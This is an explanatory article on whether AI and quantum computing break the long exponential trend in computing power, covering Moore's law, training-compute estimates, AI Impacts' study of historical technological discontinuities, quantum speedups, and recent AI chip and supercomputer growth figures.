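# Whether AI and quantum computing bring a break from steady growth in computing power

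## What a break from steady growth would be

Computing power is the amount of arithmetic that machines can do in a given time. *Future Computing*, a UK government briefing on new kinds of computer, reports that computing power has roughly doubled every two years for more than 60 years because manufacturers kept packing more transistors (tiny electronic switches) into the same area of a chip. The briefing also points to evidence that transistors are close to the physical limits on how small they can be.

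Commentators call both artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing a break with the past. AI companies have increased the computing power they use for their models far faster than chips improve. Quantum computers, experimental machines that process information by the rules of quantum physics, could in principle solve some problems that would take any ordinary computer millions of years. "Break" can mean at least three things: a sudden gain, a lasting change of pace, or a way to solve problems that faster machines alone never could.

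### Growth factors, doubling times and logarithmic charts

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. If the yearly growth factor is g, the quantity after t years is gᵗ times its starting value, and its doubling time in years is log 2 ÷ log g. A quantity that doubles every two years has a yearly factor of √2, or growth of about 41% a year. Over ten years it doubles five times, reaching 32 times its starting value. Researchers also state growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten; about 1.41× a year is about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year.

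On an ordinary chart, steady exponential growth looks almost flat at first and then seems to shoot upward. The apparent bend comes from the chart's scale. If the chart is redrawn ten years later to fit the new figures, the bend moves ten years to the right. On a logarithmic chart, equal distances up the vertical axis stand for equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000), so steady exponential growth is a straight line and faster growth is a steeper one. *Quantum Computing* (2019), a book-length assessment by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, plots worldwide semiconductor sales this way. Sales follow a straight line of 21% growth a year until roughly 1995 and then grow more slowly.

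### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore, then research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, drew a line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975. The line implied a doubling every 12 months, from one component per chip in 1959 to about 65,000 in 1975. In 1975 Moore revised the pace to a doubling every two years, according to Intel's *Press Kit*. So the most famous case of steady growth in technology had a large change in growth rate near its start. Over a decade, doubling every year gives 1,024-fold growth, while doubling every two years gives 32-fold growth.

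The National Academies describe Moore's law as a production trend sustained by a cycle of sales and investment. Better manufacturing made chips cheaper, cheaper chips sold in greater numbers, and the revenue paid for the next, harder improvement. The cost of a transistor halved roughly every two years and fell more than 30-million-fold in half a century.

The same cycle explains why a better device alone does not break the trend. By the mid-1970s, research groups were trying to build computer chips from gallium arsenide, whose transistors can outperform silicon ones, and companies later tried too. They needed sales to pay for better manufacturing, and better manufacturing to win sales, while silicon kept improving. General-purpose gallium arsenide chips never became competitive.

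### FLOP, training compute and the choice of measure

Transistors per chip is only one measure of computing power. For AI, the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* defines it as a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers, which a computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines it more broadly as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving such numbers.

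Chip makers advertise speed, measured in FLOP per second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one AI model, so it is comparable to a distance in kilometres rather than a speed in kilometres per hour.

Developers often don't disclose how much computation they used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Estimation*, a methods page from the research institute Epoch AI, describes two ways to do this. The first is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that peak in actual use, which is typically 30 to 50% for large training runs. ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 days of one V100 chip's time. At a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second and 30% utilization, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The second is to count the operations directly. A typical language model needs about six operations per parameter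 (an adjustable number inside the model) for each piece of text in the training data. Where developers disclose very little, as with OpenAI's GPT-4, Epoch AI treats its estimate as accurate only to within a factor of about 31 in either direction.

How fast and how steady growth looks depends heavily on which of these quantities is charted. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, close to the Moore's law rate of 1.41× a year. Training compute for frontier language models, the most compute-intensive of their time, has grown 5× a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. Over ten years, 1.41× a year would give a factor of about 32, 1.49× a factor of about 54, and 5× a factor of about ten million, yet all three would be straight lines on a logarithmic chart. Training compute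 has grown faster than performance per dollar because developers also buy more chips and run them for longer, so it can be true both that computing has grown steadily and that AI has left the old trend behind.

### Three senses of a break

Take a series that stands at 1 today and grows 1.41× a year.

A **jump** is a sudden gain worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. If a machine 32 times better than today's best appeared tomorrow, and growth then resumed at 1.41× a year, ten years of progress would have arrived at once. Years are a better unit than multiples because a 32-fold gain in a series already growing 5× a year is worth only a little over two years. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the research group AI Impacts calls such jumps discontinuities and sets their minimum size at ten years of progress.

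A **change in growth rate** is a lasting rise or fall in the yearly factor, with no sudden gain in level. Suppose the factor rises from 1.41 to 2 tomorrow. The change is barely visible at first, but after ten years the series reaches 1,024, the same level it would have reached with the 32-fold jump.

| Years from now | No break | 32-fold jump now | Yearly factor rises to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1 |
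| 2 | 2 | 64 | 4 |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 1,048,576 |

These two breaks, a jump and a change in growth rate, lead to the same computing power ten years from now but differ by a factor of 32 ten years after that. Telling them apart at the ten-year mark takes data from the years in between. On a logarithmic chart, a jump is a step between two parallel lines and a change in growth rate is a kink. Economists have long made the same distinction. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) tested whether shocks change a series permanently or the series returns to its trend, and allowed for a one-time change in either the level or the slope of that trend.

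A new growth rate also takes time to confirm. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* treats faster growth as a new trend only after two fast steps in a row. Book production in Western Europe is an example of a new growth rate. AI Impacts found that its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press, so yearly growth rose from about 0.7% to about 1.6%.

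A **new class of solvable problems** would come from reducing the number of steps a problem takes. Suppose the best known method for a problem of size n needs 2ⁿ steps, so each extra unit of size doubles the work. If the largest size we can solve is 100, ten years of growth in computing power at 1.41× a year would raise it to 105, and ten years at 5× a year would raise it to 123. If someone then found a method that needs only n³ steps, the count at size 100 would fall from about 10³⁰ to one million. A machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years for the old method, while a cheap laptop would finish the new one in a fraction of a second. Charts of transistors or FLOP would not show this break, because no machine would have become faster.

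An event can also break one trend without changing a related one. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its earlier trend, but the evidence, which is weak, does not clearly show that they made explosive energy cheaper. In computing, a company that spends five times as much on chips of an unchanged design can set a record for training compute without changing price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys. Similarly, a quantum computer that solved a previously intractable problem would not change the price of ordinary arithmetic. A claim that AI or quantum computing has broken the trend is incomplete without the measure and its earlier rate of growth.

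### Qubits, noise and logical qubits

An ordinary, or classical, computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which engineers make from things such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits. A qubit can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1 whose weights, a₀ and a₁, are called amplitudes. Reading, or measuring, the qubit always gives 0 or 1, with probabilities |a₀|² and |a₁|², and destroys the superposition. Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. Fifty qubits have about a quadrillion, which is why ordinary computers struggle to simulate even fairly small quantum systems.

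The amplitudes also make qubits vulnerable to noise. A classical circuit that receives a signal of 0.9 passes on a clean 1, so small disturbances disappear at every step. In a qubit, as the National Academies explain, 0.9 might be a damaged 1 or a correct 0.9, and the hardware cannot distinguish the two. Every operation is slightly imprecise, and every qubit interacts a little with its surroundings. The resulting errors build up over a long calculation until the output is useless.

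Error correction adds redundancy so that a machine can find and undo its own faults. Classical memory needs only eight extra bits to protect 64, an overhead of 12.5%. Error correction is harder for a quantum computer because quantum physics forbids copying an unknown state, so the machine cannot keep spare copies of its data. It also cannot inspect the data partway through a computation, because inspection destroys the superposition. Instead, it uses entanglement, a link between quantum objects that makes their measurement results depend on one another. The machine entangles the qubits that hold the data with extra qubits and measures only the extra ones. The results show whether and where an error has occurred without revealing the data.

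The protected qubit that results from error correction is called a logical qubit, and the noisy devices it is built from are physical qubits. Error correction can raise the number of qubits a calculation needs by many orders of magnitude, according to the National Academies. An outsider can therefore learn little about what a machine can compute from its number of physical qubits without also knowing their error rate. That number is also not guaranteed to follow a Moore's law of its own. The National Academies argue that sustained exponential growth in qubits would need exponentially growing investment, and probably the same sort of cycle of sales and reinvestment that silicon chips had.

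### Why a quantum computer is not a faster ordinary computer

A programmer can put n qubits into a superposition of all 2ⁿ candidate answers and check them in one pass, but measurement then returns a single candidate at random, which is no better than guessing. In Y Combinator's *Scott Aaronson on Computational Complexity Theory and Quantum Computers*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the popular explanation that n qubits try 2ⁿ answers at once the most common misconception about quantum computing.

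To gain anything from a quantum computer, a program has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up, much as water waves do when they cross. Amplitudes can cancel because, unlike probabilities, they can be negative. Somebody has to invent a way to do this for each kind of problem, and for many everyday tasks nobody has found one that helps.

The National Academies knew of no method for quickly loading a large body of ordinary data into a quantum state, so loading would take up most of the time on tasks with large inputs. A quantum computer also needs classical computers to control its operations and correct its errors. The academies expected it to serve as a co-processor for particular jobs.

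### Quadratic and exponential speedups

When a quantum algorithm does help, the size of the speedup varies greatly. A quadratic speedup reduces the number of steps to its square root, so a million steps become a thousand. An exponential speedup turns a step count that grows exponentially with the problem's size, n, into one that grows only as a fixed power of n, such as n³. The physics course notes *Recap* describe Peter Shor's 1994 method for factoring large numbers as exponentially faster than any known classical method. Lov Grover's 1996 method for searching an unsorted database gives a quadratic speedup. The table uses simplified formulas to show the difference, not the exact step counts of either algorithm.

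| Problem size n | Ordinary method, 2ⁿ steps | Quadratic speedup, √(2ⁿ) steps | Exponential speedup, n³ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 40 | about 10¹² | about 1 million | 64,000 |
| 80 | about 10²⁴ | about 10¹² | 512,000 |
| 160 | about 10⁴⁸ | about 10²⁴ | about 4 million |

A quadratic speedup doubles the size of problem that a given number of steps can handle, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with size. A 32-fold increase in computing power adds ten units of size instead of five. Slow hardware can also cancel the gain. If each quantum step took a million times as long as a classical one, the quadratic method would save practically no time at size 40, though it would still be about a million times faster at size 80.

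An exponential speedup outweighs almost any handicap of that kind once the problem is large enough. At size 20, the n³ method takes more steps than the method with a quadratic speedup, but at size 160 it takes fewer by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. Better classical chips are not supposed to deliver an exponential speedup. The extended Church–Turing thesis, a long-standing principle of computer science, holds that all computers differ in speed by no more than a polynomial factor, meaning one that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. According to the National Academies, quantum computing is the only known model of computation that violates this thesis.

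## Historical comparison: how often technologies have jumped ahead of trend

One way to judge how likely computing power is to jump ahead of trend is to count how often other technologies have done so. AI Impacts worked on such a count between 2015 and 2020 to learn whether AI performance was likely to jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, though the project's summary tables list 38. Ten events put at least one trend more than a century ahead of schedule.

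### How the investigation measured a jump

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. According to AI Impacts, they asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for examples, and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. For each case, they then looked for a measurable quantity with historical data. For example, Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, might have raised the amount of cotton one worker cleaned in a day, lowered the cost of cleaning it, or both.

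For every data point, the researchers estimated the rate of progress that the earlier points implied. They assumed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly followed some other shape, and they used the average rate over the period that seemed relevant. If a trend was flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards, they might compare a point from 1992 with the rate since 1967.

The size of a jump is the number of years the gain would have taken at the old rate, minus the years that actually passed. Suppose a series stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. If a series stayed flat for a century and then returned to its old trend line in a single step, the jump would be zero.

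On an exponential trend with a yearly growth factor of g, a development that stands a factor J above the level predicted for its date is worth the number of years, t, for which gᵗ = J, or

years of progress = ln J ÷ ln g.

AI Impacts also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. When the earlier data are sparse or jagged, many different lines fit them, so a new point that misses the best one is not very surprising. AI Impacts found 88 jumps of ten years or more, but judged only 20 of them robust. Fourteen of those 20 were also worth at least a century. Those 14 came from ten events, because one event can affect several trends.

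### The ten largest cases

| Event | Trend | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
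| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

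Five more events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best guess at the earlier trend, but the data behind that trend were too unclear for the gap to mean much.

Nuclear weapons relied on a physical effect that no earlier explosive had used. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power, which is growth of about 0.14% a year. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, or about 2,250 times as powerful as the best chemical explosive. With these rounded figures, the formula gives a jump of roughly 5,500 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years from more exact data, and over 3,000 with other reasonable choices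 of trend. It attributes the jump to the enormous gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei. Growth stayed fast afterwards. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, reports that the best explosive by 1960 was 5 million times as powerful as TNT, which works out at about 60% growth a year since 1945.

Rough figures leave it unclear whether the atomic bomb made explosive energy any cheaper. An additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, but that price excludes the rest of a conventional bomb.

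Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, illustrate the calculation for a straight-line trend. The record temperature had risen by 0.41 kelvin a year and stood at 35 kelvin in 1986. The next year a new ceramic reached 93 kelvin. The extra 58 kelvin equaled about 141 years of progress at the old rate, or 140 after AI Impacts subtracts the one year that had passed. Physicists had understood the leading theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* also reports that the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times the old rate, so the ceramic brought both a jump and faster growth.

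Some jumps came from gradual progress that records of the best performance did not show. Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but they could not compete until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the best liner. Intercontinental missiles later overtook aeroplanes in the same way. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump. Quantum computers could in principle follow this pattern. Engineers might improve them for decades before one became large and reliable enough to solve a practical problem faster than classical machines do.

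### What the jumps had in common

Grace divided the trends by what they measured. Jumps were most common in features that are desirable but are not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 such trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, including jumps that were not robust. The other 22 averaged 0.7. Among the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job, AI Impacts found no jump of a century or more.

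One possible explanation, from AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, is that people search hard for improvements in what they care about most, and find plenty of small ones. The same page notes that the nuclear case gives this some support, since governments cared more about the cost of destructive power than about its weight. If the explanation is right, computing speed per dollar should be among the smoother trends, because chip makers and their customers have spent decades trying to improve it. But the evidence is thin, because only three trends measured overall value after costs, and their data were especially poor.

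Jumps also tended to come with changes in the growth rate. By a quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace cautions that nobody has checked this carefully. If the pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards than before.

A new physical principle did not guarantee a jump. The eight trends closest to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps, and the energy of particle accelerators rose fairly smoothly.

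### What the investigation found for computing

None of the published case studies covers transistors per chip or computing speed per dollar. The closest are two trends in AI and several in telecommunications, and AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in any of them. The rating of the best chess program rose steadily between 1984 and 2018, except for a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of trend. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that many people regard as the start of modern AI, was only a few years ahead of trend. But that trend consisted of two years of results from one competition, so it is weak evidence of whether AlexNet was a jump. In telecommunications, AI Impacts checked how much data a link could carry and how far, from 1840 to 2015, and the total capacity of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018.

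Studies of the price of computing also point to changes in growth rate. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) estimates that the number of instructions per second a dollar could buy grew tenfold roughly every five years from the 1940s on, or about 58% a year. In the six to eight years before 2015, the rate was tenfold every 10 to 16 years, by somewhat different measures. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) found a major break in the trend around World War II, and the steady growth that people now extrapolate began after it.

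### Why fast trends rarely show a jump

The formula explains part of the difference between explosives and computers, because a jump must be far larger to equal the same number of years of progress on a fast trend than on a slow one.

| Earlier trend | Gain needed for a ten-year jump | Gain needed for a 100-year jump | Value of a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives before 1945, about 0.14% a year | 1.4% | 15% | about 5,000 years |
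| Moore's law, 1.41× a year | 32× | about 10¹⁵ × | 20 years |
| Frontier training compute, 5× a year | about 10 million × | about 10⁷⁰ × | 4.3 years |

An explosive 15% stronger than expected would have been a century ahead of trend. A chip 1,000 times better than expected would be only 20 years ahead, even though it would transform the industry. For training compute, a ten-year jump would mean beating the trend by a factor of ten million. A single machine or project is unlikely to do that, so the lack of such a jump would be very little evidence about whether anything dramatic had happened.

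The test is so demanding that a sudden 10,000-fold increase in spending could fail it. In an online discussion of jumps in AI, one commenter imagined a secret US programme that had spent about $1 trillion when the largest known AI projects cost about $100 million. At the rate at which training compute was then growing, the programme would be slightly less than four years ahead. If training compute grew 5× a year, it would be 5.7 years ahead. Both leads are too short to qualify for AI Impacts' list.

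The number of jumps in old, slow trends is a poor guide to fast ones. It can help in judging whether computing might suddenly move decades ahead of trend, but it cannot rule out a gain worth only three or four years of progress that arrives too quickly for companies or governments to adjust.

### How much of the base rate survives

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one robust jump of a century or more. This is not an estimate for all technologies, because the researchers looked for cases that seemed abrupt, then chose measures partly because they seemed likely to show a jump. AI Impacts says its sample is probably heavily skewed. It wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they occur, and it offers the results only as a "loose upper bound" on how common they are in similar trends.

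Choosing measures after the fact is also a problem, because almost any invention is far ahead on some measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Grace counts events as well as trends partly because one could define any number of similar trends around the same invention.

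The choice of curve can matter even more. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship size grew in a straight line or exponentially. But the sizes of Royal Navy warships, which the researchers used as a stand-in for ships in general, fit a curve that accelerates ever more steeply, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead. The forecaster Nuño Sempere had the same difficulty when he independently checked record times for travelling around the world. In *Discontinuous Progress*, he estimated the jump from one 1931 record at 11 years with one model and 40.5 with another.

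Old records are also patchy. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to be over a thousand years ahead of trend, but the researchers suspect that they lack records of earlier machines. Grace expects further work to change many details, but she would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three entries. That is a reasonable defence of the individual cases, some of which are far too large for small errors to matter, but it does not correct for how the sample was chosen.

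Sempere tried to correct it in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that its editors had not compiled with jumps in mind. Relying mostly on each one's Wikipedia article, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the sample. He assumed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests, which gives four technologies in 50, or 8%, and he rounded this to about 10%.

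Sempere's sample is fairer, but he judged each technology more loosely. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the project had already studied eight of his 50 technologies. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly having big jumps and one as possibly having a medium jump, but the data showed jumps in only three, all large and robust. Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to show that his estimate was badly wrong. The researcher also pointed out that broad fields such as robotics contain many separate technologies, so a field can easily have a jump somewhere in its history even if jumps are rare in each technology.

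Other commenters doubted that the exercise measures the right thing. One argued that a trend can look smooth to a few specialists, or to historians afterwards, and still surprise everyone else. Another noted that AI could stay on trend by a standard measure and still jump in some ability that matters more. Both objections limit what a smooth chart can prove, but neither is a reason to think jumps are common.

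Converting these shares into yearly odds adds more uncertainty. AI Impacts' trends averaged about one robust century-sized jump per thousand years, or 0.1% a year. Sempere also arrived at about 0.1% a year for an arbitrary technology, by multiplying his 10% chance that a technology jumps at all by a chance of about 1% a year for those that do. This agreement depends on his choice to count years from 1750 or from when the technology appeared, whichever was later. Counting from the first mention of each technology would have lowered the 1% to about 0.1%, and his final figure to about 0.01%. For AI, he raised his estimates to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point and 2% a year if one is coming, but he described the adjustment as unprincipled.

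If we know nothing else about a technological trend, a defensible starting estimate is thus a chance of around 0.1% a year, or 1% a decade, that it will jump ahead by a century's worth of progress. This is probably too high for computing, since a century of Moore's law is a quadrillion-fold increase. For a trend this fast, it is more realistic to look for changes in the growth rate.

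## Measured growth in chips and data centers

Since 2023, the price-performance of AI chips has improved at close to the pace of Moore's law. The total computing power of the chips that companies buy has grown much faster, mostly because they spend more. Judging whether the hardware itself has left its old trend requires separating improvements in chips from increases in the number bought, and knowing which improvements engineers can repeat.

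### Where faster chips came from

For decades, as transistors shrank, more of them fit on a chip, and each could switch faster without making the chip run hotter. Clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, rose with every generation, and existing programs ran faster with no changes. Transistors kept shrinking after the mid-2000s, but engineers could no longer lower their voltage in proportion, so higher clock speeds would have produced more heat than a chip could shed. Clock speeds have stayed at a few billion cycles per second since then.

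Designers instead used the extra transistors to perform more operations at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which originally drew images for video games, contain thousands of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. They suit AI because most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which can be split into many independent multiplications and additions. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, later added circuits that only multiply matrices.

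Another gain came from lower precision. Scientific computing usually stores each number in 64 or 32 bits, but neural networks still work with coarser rounding. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI training moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit between 2019 and 2025. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Going from 32 bits to 8 therefore usually quadruples peak speed, a gain that takes four years under Moore's law.

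That gain is mostly a one-off. The number of bits used to store each number can be halved only three more times before it reaches one. Even if all three halvings worked, they would give a factor of eight, equal to six years of Moore's law, and accuracy would probably suffer well before the last one. Specialization also has a limit, because designers eventually have few transistors left to reassign to matrix multiplication.

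Engineers could repeatedly improve chips by shrinking transistors, but this has become harder. According to the National Academies, by 2019 transistor costs in the most advanced processes were no longer falling at their historical rate. The consortium behind the industry's roadmap had also decided to end its projections at the sizes it expected around 2021.

The measured growth in AI chip speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues cite growth of 1.28× a year for 32-bit arithmetic and 1.38× for 16-bit. The long price-performance series in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed, so it leaves out the gains from switching to lower precision.

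### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI's estimate of 49% growth a year in price-performance avoids this problem. Epoch AI scores each chip by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second gets the same score as one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. For each quarter, it adds up the scores of all the chips sold and divides by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The result rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to about 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025.

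The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, which includes the Moore's law rate of 41%. A longer comparison shows no sign of acceleration either. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the company's P100 at its 2016 launch price, which also works out at 49% a year over nine years. This is a little below the 58% a year that AI Impacts estimated for general computing from the 1940s on, and well above the rate in the slow years just before 2015, although those figures measure instructions rather than bit-operations.

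The average smooths out large steps. The next table, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly figures, shows the price-performance of the average purchase and the share of money spent on Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100.

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
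| Q4 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 79% | 2.32 |

A chip's specifications stay the same after launch, and its price usually changes little, so average price-performance moves mainly when buyers switch to another model. Epoch AI estimates that it grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. In the second half of 2025 growth was back to about 40% a year, so neither earlier rate was a good guide to what followed.

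Blackwell stayed close to the trend. The H100 scored 0.80 on this scale in early 2023, and the first Blackwell model scored 1.72 seven quarters later, at the end of 2024. At 1.49× a year, that 2.15-fold gain would take 1.9 years. It took 1.75 years, so Blackwell was about two months ahead.

### Better chips and more chips

The computing power sold in a quarter equals the money spent multiplied by the performance per dollar, so Epoch AI's figures can be split into those two factors.

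| Period | Spending on chips | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2023 | 4.1× | 0.98× | 4.0× |
| Q4 2023 to Q4 2024 | 2.5× | 1.44× | 3.6× |
| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.6× | 1.81× | 2.8× |
| Whole period | 16× | 2.5× | 40× |

Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is proportional to its logarithm. Over the whole period, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and better value for about a quarter. In the last year, as Blackwell spread, better value accounted for slightly more than half.

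Every group of chips in the data offered slightly more performance per dollar at the end of 2023 than at the start. The average over purchases still fell (the 0.98 in the first row) because buyers changed what they bought. The H100's share of spending rose from 48% to 86%, while the share of a group that includes Google's own AI chips, which cost less for the same performance, fell from 31% to 13%.

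Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents. A chip that can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard shows that, on this measure, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, from which the company had recorded no revenue by July 2026.

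Chip sales surged dramatically in 2023, but this put them only about a year ahead of where growth of 2.5× a year would have. They ended the year 2.4 times as high as they would have at that rate, a lead equal to 0.96 years of growth. The lead would have to be ten times as long to meet AI Impacts' minimum for a break from steady growth.

Sales growth can still be uneven. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of the Google chips shipped by the manufacturer Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Most of the increase came from a rise of about 65% in the number of chips, while the average chip became about 1.2 times as powerful.

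Total computing power in use is a separate measure. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, including about 4 million in the last quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The worldwide stock tripled that year. Epoch AI put growth since 2022 at about 3.3× a year for chips from all major designers, and had earlier estimated 2.3× a year since 2019 for Nvidia chips alone.

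Epoch AI reports that capital spending at the largest cloud and internet companies, which funds these purchases, has been growing by about 70% a year. Multiplying that 1.7× growth by the 1.49× improvement in price-performance gives about 2.5×, the same as the growth in computing power sold. The match is partly luck, since capital spending also pays for buildings and power equipment. If spending stopped rising, the computing power sold each quarter would probably grow by about 1.5× a year, near the old trend.

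Epoch AI expected total capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

### Larger clusters and data centers

Training a large model requires many chips working together. Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They included a system if it used AI chips and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it opened. They fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

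Performance in this leading group grew 2.5× a year, doubling every nine months. This growth came from increases of 1.6× a year in both the number of chips per system and the performance of each chip. Performance per chip grew faster than the 1.38× a year for AI chips in general, probably because the leading systems mostly use the best chips available. Hardware costs grew 1.9× a year, so performance per dollar improved by about 1.3× a year.

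In January 2019 the leading machine was Summit, a US government supercomputer with 27,648 chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, built by the AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI), with 200,000. Colossus had over 50 times Summit's performance with about seven times as many chips, so each of its chips was at least seven times as fast as one of Summit's.

A 50-fold gain in a little over six years is about 1.9× a year, which is below the 2.5× trend because Summit was unusually large for its time. Pilz and colleagues found several such machines from 2017 and 2018, well above the trend line for later systems. They say including earlier data would probably lower their estimate of growth in the number of chips. Some of the rapid growth since 2019 may therefore be companies catching up with what governments had already built.

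AI supercomputers have still outpaced conventional ones, growing 2.5× a year. The paper puts growth in the fastest machine on the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, at 1.45× a year from 1994 to 2023. This seems too low, because the record on that list rose from about 170 billion operations a second in late 1994 to about 1.2 billion billion in 2023, which is 1.7× a year. Company-owned AI systems grew 2.7× a year and public-sector ones 1.9×. Both groups could buy similar chips, so different budgets probably explain most of the gap.

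Power use by the leading systems doubled every year, from 13 megawatts (MW) for Summit to about 300 MW for Colossus, as much as 250,000 US households use. Performance per watt improved 1.34× a year, almost entirely because of new chips. Improving cooling and power conversion could save little more, because the two already took only a small share of the electricity in the best data centers.

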